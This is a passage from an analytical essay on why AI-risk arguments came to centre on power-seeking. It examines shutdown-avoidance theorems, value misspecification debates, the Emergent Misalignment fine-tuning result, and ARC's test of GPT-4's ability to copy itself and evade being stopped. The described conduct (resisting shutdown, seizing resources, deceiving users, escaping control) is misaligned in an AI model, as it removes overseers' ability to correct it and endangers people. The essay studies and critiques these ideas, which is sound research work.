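The argument's apparent generality could still have attracted people to it. Thorstad observes that many authors have understood the case for power-seeking as relying on few substantive assumptions about an AI's motivations, and people can adopt an argument because it looks general and notice the missing assumptions later. Christiano's definition and Turner's conjecture both came early enough to have contributed to the change. But Bostrom had offered the same generality in 2012, so it can't be the whole explanation.

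Goal-agnosticism is easier to defend as a way of planning precautions. Carlsmith distinguishes "motivation control", shaping what an AI wants, from "option control", shaping the options it has. Societies use both against crime, by teaching children that it's wrong and by making it difficult. A bank can build a vault without knowing what a robber would buy with the money, and developers can limit an AI's access to money and computers without knowing what it would use them for. But they do have to ask what it wants when estimating how likely it is to attempt a takeover, or how bad the world would be if it succeeded.

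## Did mathematical results favour power-seeking?

Bostrom argued only informally that agents with very different goals would want the same means. In December 2019, Alexander Turner and four co-authors posted a preprint that proved theorems about a version of this claim, and presented the paper at NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference, in 2021. A proof can persuade people who distrust thought experiments, so these theorems might explain why power-seeking moved to the centre of the debate.

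*Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) was partly a response to the objection, made by Pinker and others, that people who fear power-hungry machines are projecting human instincts onto them. The paper argues that the tendency to seek power comes from the structure of an agent's environment and doesn't require such instincts.

### Measuring power

Turner and colleagues use a Markov decision process, a standard model in reinforcement learning (training by reward). It has a set of states, the actions an agent can take in each state, and the probability that each action leads to each next state. A reward function gives every state a number, which the agent collects whenever it is in that state. The agent has a discount rate γ between 0 and 1, so a reward *t* steps in the future counts for γ^*t* of its value. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that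 gives the largest expected total of discounted reward.

Let *V*(*s*, *R*) be this largest total for an agent that starts in state *s* with reward function *R*. Turner and colleagues think of power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, so they average over many reward functions:

POWER(*s*) = (1 − γ)/γ × average of [*V*(*s*, *R*) − *R*(*s*)]

The formula subtracts *R*(*s*) because the agent is already in state *s* and can't change that reward. The fraction in front converts the total to a per-step figure, since the total would otherwise grow without limit as γ approached 1.

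For example, suppose the reward for each state is a random number between 0 and 1. After shutdown, an agent stays in one state forever and receives an average reward of 1/2 per step, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can move to either of two states and stay there can choose the better one. The larger of two random numbers averages 2/3, so this agent's power is 2/3. With nine states to choose from, it would be 9/10. The shut-down agent's power isn't zero because the formula includes reward the agent receives by luck.

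An action that leads to more power isn't always the best one. Turner and colleagues describe a small environment in which one action leads to a state with power 3/4 and another to a state with power 2/3. The second action is still optimal with probability 2/3, because going to the more powerful state is a detour for most goals. They therefore need a separate argument to show that optimal policies tend to seek power.

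### Counting reward functions

The argument works by swapping rewards between states. Suppose an agent has to choose between shutdown and a room with two possible end states, A and B. It cares only about where it ends up, and the three end states have rewards of 10, 5 and 0 in some order. There are six possible orders:

| Shutdown | A | B | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 5 | 0 | Shutdown |
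| 10 | 0 | 5 | Shutdown |
| 5 | 10 | 0 | Room |
| 0 | 10 | 5 | Room |
| 5 | 0 | 10 | Room |
| 0 | 5 | 10 | Room |

Four of the six orders favour the room. If the room has *n* end states, the highest reward falls equally often on each of the *n* + 1 end states, including shutdown, so *n*/(*n* + 1) of the orders favour the room. With 99 end states in the room, only one order in a hundred favours shutdown.

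The general theorems apply to more complicated environments. Turner and colleagues start with a reward function and consider every way of reassigning its rewards to different states. If one action gives the agent all the options that another does, up to a relabelling of states, and some extra ones, then at least as many of these reassignments favour the first action as favour the second. This holds for any reward function, so they don't have to assume that rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1.

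Their shutdown result applies to agents that maximize average reward over the very long run. Shutdown is a single state that the agent can never leave, while staying on usually gives it access to many others. In Pac-Man, for instance, running into a ghost leads to one "game over" screen, but a living player can still reach thousands of outcomes. Most reward functions therefore favour avoiding the ghost, even though most of them look nothing like the game's scoring system.

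Seeking power in this sense can be harmless. Turner and colleagues suggest that a robot crossing a room would tend not to break a vase immediately, because an intact vase leaves more options open.

"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" says that its results don't prove that superintelligent AI would seek power. Its theorems assume a finite environment that the agent can observe completely, and an agent that behaves optimally, which trained systems rarely do. The paper also notes that AI designers usually try to choose a good reward function, so some ways of reassigning rewards among states are more likely than others.

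### From optimal agents to trained ones

*Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) dropped the assumption that the agent behaves optimally. It covers any procedure that turns a setting, such as a reward function, into a decision. The procedure is "retargetable" towards survival if, for every setting that makes it choose death, swapping some of the setting's values produces one that makes it choose survival. If *n* such swaps all produce different settings, then at least *n* settings lead to survival for each one that leads to death.

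A procedure that always chose death would not be retargetable, because changing its settings would not change its choice. Weak learning algorithms can fail to be retargetable for a similar reason. In Montezuma's Revenge, an adventure game that is hard for AI, the learning algorithm DQN never finds its way out of the first room, so rewards placed elsewhere in the game cannot teach it to leave. A better explorer, such as Go-Explore, can learn to leave if the reward is outside the room. Turner and Tadepalli speculate that more capable training methods will be more retargetable, and so more likely to produce agents that seek power.

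This is a reasonable argument about what a training method *could* produce, but it still relies on counting settings. Turner and Tadepalli list several cases where their results would not be concerning or would not apply, including when the AI is aligned with human interests.

Krakovna and Kramar (2023) try to take training into account in *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents*. They point out that developers shape an AI's goals, so the AI doesn't get a random goal from all possible ones. They therefore consider only goals that fit everything the agent did in training.

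Their example is CoinRun, a game in which the agent is trained to collect a coin that is always at the end of the level. "Reach the coin" and "reach the end of the level" therefore both fit the training. When researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the end.

Krakovna and Kramar then imagine that the agent enters a new situation, where it can accept shutdown or carry on. They assume that it collects the reward for shutdown only once, whereas it can return to some other states repeatedly. An agent that prefers shutdown must therefore assign it a higher reward than any repeatable state. Swapping the reward for shutdown with the reward for a repeatable state makes the agent prefer to carry on. The new goal still fits the training, which included neither state. With *n* repeatable states there are *n* swaps, so at least *n*/(*n* + 1) of the goals that fit the training lead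 the agent to avoid shutdown.

This is the best of these results for someone worried about real systems, because it explains why good behaviour in training might not carry over. But it depends on some strong assumptions:

- The agent learns a goal during training.
- Each goal that fits the training is equally likely.
- The agent cares a lot about later rewards, and no reward is negative.
- The agent can't get back from the new situation to any state it saw in training.

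The assumption that all these goals are equally likely seems especially doubtful. In CoinRun, the agent learned a simple goal that was closely related to what it had done before. This supports the claim that training can leave an agent's goal undetermined, but it isn't evidence that the agent's preferences in new situations are random.

Turner has also raised doubts about applying such theorems to trained systems. His *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022) describes the later work as translating the theory from optimal policies to "learned, real-world policies". But in a footnote to their 2022 paper, Turner and Tadepalli say that they use the term "reward function" loosely for a trained agent's goals. They cite Turner's essay *Reward is not the optimization target*, in which he argues that a trained AI need not want the reward. He makes the same point in a warning he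 later added to his post on the catastrophic convergence conjecture. If he is right, showing that most reward functions favour survival doesn't show that most trained agents would want to survive.

### Does avoiding shutdown lead to disempowering people?

Even if the theorems did apply to trained systems, they would mostly be about shutdown. Thorstad objects that this shifts the premise. The argument has to show that AI systems would try to disempower humanity, and a tendency to avoid shutdown doesn't show this. If an AI did try, its reasons for avoiding shutdown would help explain why people couldn't easily stop it.

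Turner and colleagues conjecture that agents which care enough about the future would tend to gather resources "to the detriment of any other agents in the environment". They say they don't yet understand formally when seeking power in their sense would disempower others.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Dmitri Gallow also finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open. But according to Thorstad, Gallow argues that disempowering humans might close off options, for instance by leaving the AI with fewer agents to interact with. And an agent that prefers to keep its options open needn't want to maximize the chance that they stay open.

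Agents can also have power without taking it from each other. Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, imagines friends ordering pizza who are all so deferential that if any of them suggests a topping, the others will agree. Each friend therefore has complete power over the order. Tarsney thinks power becomes at least partly competitive when agents want different things and won't give way, which is the case people worry about with AI. But this adds an assumption about what the agents want.

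A defender could reply that resisting shutdown is bad enough. An AI that stops its operators from switching it off has kept power they didn't intend it to have, as Carlsmith's grid AI does when it resists the engineers. I think this is right, but an AI could resist shutdown without threatening humanity as a whole.

### Dreamland and the old lady

Thorstad also argues that if the counting argument worked, it would suggest an easy way to make AI safe. Developers could replace the single shutdown state with "Dreamland", a large network of states that the agent can move around in but never leave. In each state, the agent does something harmless, such as counting a different sheep. If the room has two end states and Dreamland has 98, 98 out of every 100 ways of placing the highest reward put it in Dreamland. Most agents should then enter Dreamland, by the same reasoning that predicted they would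 avoid shutdown.

Someone who accepts this conclusion has an easy solution to the problem. The more natural response is that an intelligent agent would see that all the states in Dreamland are practically the same and treat them like a single shutdown state. Thorstad is sympathetic to this response, but if it is right, we can't predict what an agent will do by counting states.

A defender could say that the states outside Dreamland differ in ways that matter to many goals, while one sheep is much like another. This is a plausible reason to count the outside world as offering more options, but it depends on which differences are likely to matter to the AI's goals, so the count is no longer independent of those goals.

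Thorstad's deepest objection is that agents act on the values they have, not on rearrangements of them. He imagines choosing between helping an old lady across the street, which he values at 1, and robbing her, which he values at −100. Swapping the two numbers would make him a robber, but this doesn't mean he narrowly avoided becoming one. Adding blackmail and murder to the list raises the share of rearrangements that favour a crime from half to three quarters, but it doesn't make him any more likely to commit one.

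Garfinkel's comparison with car parts makes a similar point. Krakovna and Kramar's result partly answers this, because training can't directly determine an agent's preferences about situations it has never encountered. Thorstad would reply that a superintelligent AI with reasonably good training could work out that shutting itself down is better than disempowering humanity. None of the theorems addresses whether it would also *care* about this, which is an empirical question.

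### Ranking options by power

Tarsney instead considers an agent that knows the probabilities of various outcomes and maximizes its expected utility, and he assumes almost nothing about which outcomes it prefers. An option gives the agent more power if it lets the agent bring about a wider range of probabilities over outcomes.

If one option allows everything another does and more, an agent with randomly chosen goals is more likely to choose it. If the broader option expands what the agent can do in every direction, the agent is almost certain to choose it. Survival usually fits this description, at least in an idealized case, because a living agent could do nothing and get the same results as a dead one.

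Gallow warns that some definitions of power make it trivially true that power is useful. Tarsney accepts that his first results are simple, but notes that they also show when an agent would give something up or take a risk to gain power. The results rarely apply exactly, though, because most real choices open up some possibilities and close off others.

Tarsney proves that no complete ranking of options by power can predict what agents will tend to choose unless we know more about their goals. His proof compares two options. The first lets an agent rule out any single outcome, leaving the others equally likely. The second lets it make any single outcome three times as likely as each of the others. The table shows each option's expected utility for two kinds of agent when there are ten possible outcomes.

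| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Make one outcome likelier |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: one outcome is worth 0 and the rest are worth 1 | 1 | about 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome is worth 1 and the rest are worth 0 | about 0.11 | 0.25 |

The easy-to-please agent wants to avoid the one bad outcome, while the hard-to-please agent wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Neither option is simply more powerful, so we can't predict the choice without knowing which kind of agent is more common.

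Tarsney makes an exception for nearly absolute power, meaning the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. He thinks it would tempt most agents that maximize expected utility, unless they were already very satisfied or the downsides of seeking it were very large. In a world with many powerful actors, where nobody can get that much control, he thinks the usefulness of power may be of relatively little help in predicting what AI systems would do. His conclusion is close to Carlsmith's informal one, that an AI's particular motives matter much less when takeover is easy.

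### Did the theorems come early enough?

The theorems can't explain Christiano's post on influence-seeking, which appeared in March 2019, nine months before the preprint. They came before Ngo's 2020 report and Carlsmith's 2021 report, and they could have influenced Carlsmith, who cites the 2019 version in a footnote.

Carlsmith's informal argument doesn't depend on the theorems about optimal policies, and neither does his stated reason for focusing on power-seeking. He answers the objection about human instincts without them too. He takes more seriously the possibility that developers could train AI systems not to seek power, since nobody was trying to do this when humans evolved. The theorems don't address that possibility.

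An earlier theorem had not shifted researchers' emphasis to power-seeking. By 2016, Benson-Tilsen and Soares had published a formal model in which an agent divides resources among the regions of its world. Its quite specific assumptions about how resources grow and move may have limited its appeal. Still, if researchers had only been waiting for a proof, some would probably have changed their emphasis then.

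After Carlsmith's report, the theorems seem to have been mostly a response to the power-seeking framing rather than a source of it. Turner and Tadepalli say they don't make the case for risk from power-seeking, and refer readers to Carlsmith. Krakovna and Kramar begin by citing Carlsmith and Ngo on why power-seeking matters. Thorstad thinks theorists turned to formal proofs because the informal arguments had failed to persuade people.

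The mathematics may have helped in a smaller way by giving people a single concept. Tarsney notes that power plays little explicit role in Omohundro's 2008 paper or Bostrom's 2012 paper, which discuss survival, resources and other means separately. Turner and colleagues offered one quantity that covers many of these means. This could have made "power-seeking" a more natural name for the whole argument, although Christiano was already using "influence" in much the same way.

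### Theorems about wrong values

Mathematics could explain the shift only if it favoured power-seeking over wrong values, and there were theorems about wrong values too. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020), by Simon Zhuang and Dylan Hadfield-Menell, considers an AI whose objective leaves out some of the things a person cares about. Because resources are limited, the AI can eventually improve what the objective includes only by taking resources from what it omits. The paper proves that, under certain conditions, optimizing any incomplete objective indefinitely makes the person's overall situation arbitrarily bad.

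A small example with invented numbers shows how this can happen. Suppose a person cares about two things, *x* and *y*, and has 100 units of resources, some of them idle at first. The true value of a situation is the logarithm of *x* plus the logarithm of *y*, but the AI's objective includes only *x*.

| Stage | *x* | *y* | True value |
|---|---|---|---|
| At the start, with 40 units idle | 10 | 50 | 6.2 |
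| The AI has used the idle units | 50 | 50 | 7.8 |
| It has taken most of *y* | 99 | 1 | 4.6 |
| It has taken nearly all of *y* | 99.99 | 0.01 | 0.0 |
| It has taken still more | 99.9999 | 0.0001 | −4.6 |

At first the AI does exactly what the person hoped, and someone who stopped watching after the second stage would think the objective was good. In the earlier square-root example, leaving out *y* reduced the value to zero, but here the value can fall without limit.

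This formalizes the worry in *Value is Fragile*, but only for objectives that leave something out. It has weaknesses similar to those of the power-seeking theorems. It shows what strong optimization of a bad objective would do, but not how likely training is to produce such an objective or how strongly a real AI would pursue it. It appeared after Turner's preprint but before Carlsmith's report, so both sides had formal results while the emphasis was changing.

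Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the outcome can improve if the person updates the objective over time. In the example, the person could add *y* after the second stage, before the AI began to take resources from *y*. But this works only if the AI allows the change, and an AI pursuing *x* alone would have a reason to prevent it.

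## Did language models that grasp human values weaken the older argument?

The argument from wrong values assumes that people will probably leave something important out of an AI's goals. This seemed hard to avoid when programmers expected to write the goals themselves. In March 2023, OpenAI released GPT-4, a language model (an AI system trained on enormous amounts of text to predict what comes next). People could describe a situation to it in plain English and get a sensible answer about what would be right. It usually did what they meant, even when their instructions were incomplete.

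Some people concluded that Yudkowsky had expected that AI would never understand human values, and that GPT-4 had proved him wrong. He denies ever expecting this, most directly in his later note on *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*. The most careful argument based on GPT-4 doesn't include that claim about him.

### Barnett's argument

Matthew Barnett made that argument in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* (2023). An AI understands human values if it can predict what people would approve of, and it cares about them if it acts to promote them. Barnett focuses on a separate task that MIRI called value identification, which he takes to mean obtaining an explicit function that judges outcomes about as accurately as an ordinary person would. An AI could understand human values without giving anyone such a function, since it might lie about what it knows or refuse to answer.

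Barnett agrees that MIRI never thought a superintelligence would fail to understand people, but he claims that its researchers expected value identification to be hard, and he quotes them as evidence. Soares wrote in 2016 that safely extracting preferences from a model of a human "would be no easy task". In a 2017 talk, he described the scene in *Fantasia* where Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron and the broom floods the room. Soares called this a fairly realistic depiction of AI, and said the first difficulty was that Mickey's objective left out other things he cared about. MIRI's research agenda from the same year described a hypothetical AI that cures cancer by stealing resources and kidnapping test subjects.

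Barnett argued that GPT-4 came close to providing the function MIRI thought would be hard to get. In his view, it could tell good outcomes from bad ones nearly as well as an average person, at least in text, and would report its judgments when asked. He expected people could soon ask a more advanced model whether an outcome was good and use its answers as an adequate "human value function". He didn't claim that GPT-4 cared about human values or that the whole alignment problem was now easy.

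He also thinks people read too much into the complexity of human values. In his view, it shows only that an AI has to learn them, because nobody could program them rule by rule. MIRI's 2017 agenda had already made this point by comparing values to cats, which a system can learn to identify in pictures from examples even though nobody can write a rule for doing so.

Barnett guesses that MIRI was pessimistic because its researchers expected machines to master language only shortly before they reached human-level intelligence, when it would be too late to use that ability for safety. In 2010, someone wrote that controlling Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English, and Yudkowsky replied that he would try to remember the line. Bensinger, who also worked at MIRI, later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted AI would be so good with language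 so early.

To use the function, developers could have a language model grade the results of another AI's actions and then train that AI to get good grades. Barnett thought this strategy had a better than even chance of working to his satisfaction if researchers solved several other problems, including how to get the trained AI to adopt the intended goal. If it instead learned to want high grades and then read about a harmful passage that tricks the grader, it might produce that passage.

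### Knowing and caring

Yudkowsky replied that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He thought the hard part was getting all the detail of human values into its goals, by a process that developers don't control well. He compared better predictions of human judgments to better ball bearings for a perpetual motion machine, which might be needed but shouldn't make anyone much more hopeful about building the machine.

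Soares said that choosing something worth optimizing for was less than 20% of the problem. Bensinger didn't think MIRI had ever considered Barnett's function an important part of alignment. He pointed out that people can already make human-level moral judgments, so a machine that matches them has to provide some further benefit.

Another participant said that a program could also get moral advice by dialling a random phone number and asking whoever answers what is good. This takes very little code, but nobody thinks it makes a superintelligence safe. A critic answered that the person on the phone would be slow and know little about the decision, whereas a language model inside the AI could follow its reasoning as it happened. The language model would give more useful advice, but the AI would still have to want to take it.

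The historical dispute is partly about the purpose of MIRI's examples. Someone who had worked on the cauldron example said it was meant to expose a gap in the theory of rational agents, since nobody could write a simple formal description of an optimizer that would fill a cauldron and then stop. It was not meant to predict that real machines would struggle with the task. Soares also pointed out that he had warned in the abstract of his own paper that a machine could understand its designers' intentions without acting on them.

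Barnett seems right that MIRI presented specifying the objective as a serious difficulty. But MIRI wrote in the same documents that understanding human values isn't enough, so he can't show that its case rested mainly on specification. A year later he wrote that careless wording had led people to misread his post. He restated his point as a claim about behaviour, saying that many people around 2015 expected a general AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly to extremes, while language models usually act on what the user meant.

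Critics who distinguish between knowing human values and caring about them have to say how anyone could tell the two apart. One participant asked what evidence showed that GPT-4 only predicted human preferences and didn't share them. Another thought that current models do care about people's preferences to some extent, but that this caring had to survive much stronger optimization. He would be more optimistic if developers could, without separate filters, make models that users couldn't trick into breaking their rules.

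Even if training can give an AI the goals it understands, better understanding may not make the right ones more likely. Suppose training tends to produce the simplest goal that leads to good performance. An AI with a detailed model of the world can describe human values briefly, but it can describe other goals briefly as well.

Suppose each additional bit of description halves the chance that training produces a goal. If, to use invented numbers, human values take 40 bits to describe and a rival goal takes 30, the rival is about 1,000 times as likely. If better understanding shortens both descriptions by 10 bits, the odds stay the same. They improve only if the description of human values shortens by more than the rival's. If the figures fell to 25 and 20, the rival would be 32 times as likely. Learning from human writing might have this effect, but GPT-4's good answers to moral questions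 don't establish that it does.

### How good does the judgment have to be?

MIRI's defenders also doubted that ordinary moral judgment was the right target. Some of the confusion arose because "human values" can mean either what people report when asked or what they would want after idealized reflection. GPT-4 can describe the first fairly well, but the second might require moral ideas that nobody has yet written down.

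Soares didn't think GPT-4, or ordinary people, could directly name something that would be safe for a superintelligence to optimize. He suggested a test in which researchers train a model only on text from before 1991 and ask it what a superintelligent machine should do. He didn't expect upcoming models to invent one of the indirect solutions alignment researchers have proposed, such as having the machine work out what people would want on reflection.

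Barnett replied that this standard is much higher than the early examples suggest. In the Outcome Pump example, a person wants their mother out of a burning building alive and unhurt, an outcome almost anyone can recognize. Another participant complained that MIRI's defenders used everyday mistakes to illustrate the problem, then asked for superhuman judgment once a machine could avoid those mistakes.

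How closely an AI must match human judgment depends on what it is for. If it will run the future without correction, a function that matches our judgment in familiar cases might still fail badly in the strange cases that extreme optimization would reach. A looser match could be enough for an AI with a narrower job. Yudkowsky himself had recommended trying to build AI for limited tasks first, and Barnett thinks GPT-4 was substantial progress towards that. But a model that is safe when it only writes text may not be safe when it controls a robot, because it would have many more opportunities to act on small differences between its values and ours.

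### The cure for cancer

Philosophers have made a similar argument about language models. Thorstad credits Simon Goldstein and Cameron Domenico Kirk-Giannini (2023) with stressing that these models grasp morality well, which makes them much less likely to exploit a badly worded goal. Thorstad takes his own example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who imagined a superintelligence that tries to cure cancer as quickly as possible and gives every living person tumours to test drugs on them.

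Thorstad asked GPT-4o, a later OpenAI model, to suppose that it was a superintelligent computer whose sole aim was to cure cancer as quickly as possible. It listed sensible strategies. When he asked whether it would infect everyone with tumours to speed up the research, it refused and said that its purpose was to save lives and reduce suffering. He had given it the bad goal from Russell's story, and its answers reflected the values that goal left out, without his having to state them.

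This makes Russell's example less convincing as a forecast of how a language model would interpret a request, but it is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence would do with real laboratories and patients. Thorstad asked one model about an imaginary situation, and an AI that knew the right answer could give it whether or not it cared. He has a better reply to examples involving simple game-playing agents, because he can argue that training on nearly all areas of human knowledge leaves less room for such crude mistakes.

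Thorstad argues that the leading defences of the argument from power-seeking don't establish that developers will produce AI systems so badly misaligned that they would disempower humanity. If language models' moral understanding makes bad goals less likely, it weakens the power-seeking account as well as the wrong-values account, because both need something to be wrong with the AI's goals.

### When narrow training changes a model's values

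One experiment gives better evidence that a model can know what people value and still behave badly. In *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o (trained it further) on 6,000 examples in which an assistant gives a user code with security flaws and doesn't mention them. They then asked the model questions unrelated to programming.

The fine-tuned model sometimes said that AI should enslave humans, gave malicious advice or tried to deceive the user. It gave misaligned answers about 20% of the time on a selected set of questions, while the original GPT-4o gave none. On a broader set chosen in advance, the rate was about 6%. The team's 2026 follow-up in *Nature* reported rates as high as 50% in some cases.

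In a control experiment, the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, and the model didn't become broadly misaligned. So insecure code alone didn't cause the misalignment, and the apparent intention behind it mattered. The model probably still knew what people value, since the examples taught it nothing new about ethics, but a small amount of training had changed how it acted on that knowledge.

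This supports the distinction between knowing human values and caring about them, and makes it harder to treat a model's good answers as proof of settled values. But Betley and colleagues deliberately chose harmful training examples, so the experiment doesn't show that ordinary training has the same effect. The bad answers were also easy to recognize as bad. They sounded like a film villain, not like an AI pursuing a goal that no human would think of.

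### The 2025 book

Yudkowsky and Soares restated their case in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). The danger they describe there comes from motives that developers neither choose nor see, and no longer from a programmer who writes down the wrong goal. Developers train a system until it behaves well, but according to the book, the motives behind that behaviour will be a tangle of strange drives that happen to earn high scores in training. The same drives would lead to catastrophe in a much more powerful system or in unfamiliar situations.

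Yudkowsky and Soares often compare training with natural selection, which favoured people who had more descendants but produced people who use contraception. People now understand what evolution selected for and mostly don't care. The comparison therefore doesn't depend on machines being bad at ethics, and GPT-4's grasp of human values doesn't refute it.

The book also explains why such an AI would take power. If the AI has many complicated preferences, at least one will probably have no natural limit, so it could always use more matter and energy to satisfy that preference slightly better. In this argument, power-seeking still follows from wrong values.

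In an essay on the book, Carlsmith doubts that the motives have to be so strange. Evolution couldn't point people directly at genetic fitness, because they had no concept of it until recently. Language models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early in training, so those concepts are more likely to shape their motives. He adds that when current models deceive people or resist shutdown, they mostly do so for reasons people can recognize, such as finishing a task. He also thinks that people who count a model's bad behaviour as evidence that alignment is hard should count its good behaviour as evidence that alignment is easier.

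Carlsmith nevertheless finds it plausible that the motives of current systems would look quite alien if we understood them. For the sake of argument, he also accepts value fragility for long-term goals that an AI optimizes very hard. His main reply is that developers should build an AI that follows instructions and rejects opportunities to take power, rather than one whose long-term goals they would trust that much. He thinks this approach leaves more room for error.

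He compares this to image recognition. Image classifiers make mistakes that no person would make, but they can still be reliable enough to use, even on pictures unlike those they trained on. Similarly, an AI with strange motives might be safe if it behaved well in the dangerous situations it actually encountered.

For this to work, the AI has to care about what kind of action it is taking as well as about the results. Someone with a strict rule against lying won't lie today, even if telling the truth will lead them to tell five lies later. Carlsmith wants an AI to treat instructions the same way. It would obey an order to shut down now, even though shutting down would prevent it from obeying later orders.

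Carlsmith also objects to the book's inference that a single unlimited preference would lead an AI to take over. Such a preference gives the AI *some* reason to take over, but its aversion to the necessary actions, or to failure, could outweigh that reason. He thinks Yudkowsky and Soares assume a system so dominant that taking over has almost no downside for it. This may be a fair assumption about a superintelligence, but Carlsmith is mainly interested in less capable systems that could help researchers make later ones safe.

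The hardest cases for his proposal are AI systems that pursue results over a long period. A company might want an AI that makes as much money as possible without breaking the law. When the law limits profits, a capable system might find a harmful plan that its rules don't cover. Alien motives make this worse because it is harder to predict how the AI will apply a rule in a new situation. Carlsmith, who was about to join Anthropic but wrote in a personal capacity, calls it "extremely dangerous" to rely on smarter-than-human systems with such motives to refuse power.

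Yudkowsky and Soares agree with Carlsmith that building an AI that accepts correction is a better near-term aim than building one that could be trusted to rule, though they disagree about whether anyone can do it with current methods. Both sides therefore aim for a system that doesn't take power, even if its values are imperfect.

### Did the models arrive in time?

GPT-4 came too late to start the change of emphasis, since Ngo and Carlsmith had both built their arguments around power by 2021. GPT-3 appeared in 2020, but it followed instructions much less reliably, and Carlsmith's stated reason for focusing on power-seeking had nothing to do with language models.

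The older argument was still in use when the change began. *Disentangling arguments for the importance of AI safety*, a blog post from January 2019, includes the argument that nobody can write down a utility function that precisely describes human values, and that an AI optimizing hard for any other function would seize control and build a future with very little of what we value. But the post presents this as one of several arguments for working on AI safety, so the case for that work already didn't depend on it alone two months before Christiano wrote about influence-seeking.

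People could also doubt the premise without considering language models. In his 2020 interview with Lempel and colleagues, Garfinkel pointed out that machine learning already produced behaviour too subtle for anyone to specify, such as recognizing faces and flying helicopters. He asked why human preferences should be different. Such doubts, which came from machine learning in general, may have helped weaken the older framing early on.

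Language models better explain why the older framing didn't recover after 2023. Interest in AI risk grew quickly that year, and writers could have returned to stories about machines that take wishes too literally. But by then any reader could try such a story on a chatbot, as Thorstad later did, and get the sensible answer. To persuade that reader, a writer had to explain why an AI that knew the right answer might not act on it. A story about an AI that hides its aims and seeks power explains this more directly than one about a badly worded wish, although the 2025 book shows that the wrong-values account could be adapted too.

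## Is power-seeking easier to observe than wrong values?

Nobody can yet determine what a language model values by inspecting its internals. Its answers to moral questions don't show this either, since it could answer correctly without having the values those answers express. But people can observe whether an AI copies itself to another computer, spends money without permission or stops someone from switching it off. If this makes power-seeking easier to test for than wrong values, researchers who wanted evidence had a reason to base their case on it. This could explain how the change of emphasis began only if they had such evidence, or at least hoped to get it, by about 2021.

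### What people had observed by 2023

Hadshar's *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* is the best record of the early evidence. It compares specification gaming, goal misgeneralization and power-seeking. Hadshar interviewed six researchers who work on existential risk from AI, but no sceptics.

Specification gaming had the strongest evidence. One collection contained more than 70 examples, mostly from simple environments such as games, but some systems had already caused real-world harm. One system used in healthcare judged how sick patients were by the predicted cost of their care. Because unequal access to healthcare led to less spending on Black patients, the system rated them as less sick than White patients even when they had more chronic illnesses.

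The evidence for goal misgeneralization was weaker. Every example came from a demonstration, and researchers could see only what the systems did. They couldn't tell what goal, if any, a system had learned. It was also hard to distinguish a wrong goal from a lack of skill. An image system that calls a tumour malignant whenever the picture contains a ruler has learned the wrong rule, but it will also be bad at diagnosis, so developers are unlikely to release it.

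In her abstract, Hadshar reports that there are no public empirical examples of misaligned power-seeking. She is slightly more careful in the body of her review, where she writes that some agents had sought power in toy environments but that she knew of no convincing case in the real world. AI Impacts' *New report*, a summary of the review, says only that she could not find clear examples.

In 2023, then, the failure people could observe best was a system satisfying a badly chosen objective, which is also the failure closest to the wrong-values account. Such a system behaves much like Yudkowsky's Outcome Pump, which did what its user asked and killed her mother in the process. Hadshar expected power-seeking mainly because of Bostrom's argument and the later theorems.

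Some of the researchers she interviewed reasoned similarly. Victoria Krakovna guessed that conceptual arguments should get about 60% of the weight and empirical examples 40%, though she said she was pulling the numbers out of the air. She suspected that existing systems weren't goal-directed enough to show real power-seeking. Jacob Hilton didn't think there was really any empirical evidence for power-seeking. A third researcher agreed that details about what current systems can do weren't very important to their view of the risk.

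Six interviews are a small sample, but they are consistent with the dates. Ngo and Carlsmith had built their arguments around power by 2021, and two years later a reviewer looked for real cases of power-seeking and found none. Observed cases therefore can't have led them to the newer framing.

### The first tests

In 2022, Ethan Perez and colleagues tested language models with questionnaires written partly by other language models. According to Hadshar, the models gave answers indicating they were willing to acquire resources, keep their options open and protect their goals. Larger models, and models with more training on human feedback, were more likely to express a desire to seek power and avoid shutdown.

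The trend is more worrying than any single answer, because it suggests that the problem could grow as models improve. But a model can express a wish for power without acting on it. Hadshar pointed out that the models might have been repeating similar statements from their training data, which includes many stories about ambitious machines. A questionnaire about power therefore has the same weakness as one about values.

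Pan and colleagues (2023) tested actions instead of answers with MACHIAVELLI, a set of text games in which an agent reads a scene and chooses its next action from a menu. *Aligning Machiavellian Agents* (2025) describes the power score. Each scene has labels for four kinds of influence: physical energy, money, effects on other characters' well-being and effects on social status. The score is the agent's total across all four kinds in a game, averaged over several games. For example, a hypothetical agent that gained 3 units of money and 1 of status in one game, then 5 and 1 in another, would score 5.

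*AI Deception* (2023) reports that agents trained only to reach the games' goals were the best at reaching them and also had the highest rate of unethical behaviour. GPT-4 also showed a sharp trade-off between reaching goals and behaving ethically. This is useful evidence that ruthless behaviour can help an agent succeed, but it is weaker evidence of misalignment, because the games rewarded the agents for reaching those goals. Similarly, a Monopoly player who buys every property has gained power, but that doesn't suggest the player's objectives have gone wrong.

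OpenAI's *GPT-4 System Card*, a March 2023 document about the model's risks, describes a test closer to the real world. It first argues that the best plans for most possible objectives involve gaining power along the way, and cites formal results that power-seeking is "optimal for most reward functions and many types of agents". It then explains that OpenAI was particularly interested in testing for power-seeking because of the high risks it could present, so the argument had led to the test.

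The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a nonprofit, carried out the test by connecting GPT-4 to a simple program that let it run code, reason step by step and delegate work to copies of itself. ARC then examined whether this system could earn more money, set up more copies of itself and make itself harder to stop, given a cloud computing service to run on, a small amount of money and an account that gave it access to a language model. In preliminary tests, GPT-4 was ineffective at this. ARC had only early versions of the model and couldn't train them further for the task, so OpenAI said a reliable judgement about the released version would require more experiments.

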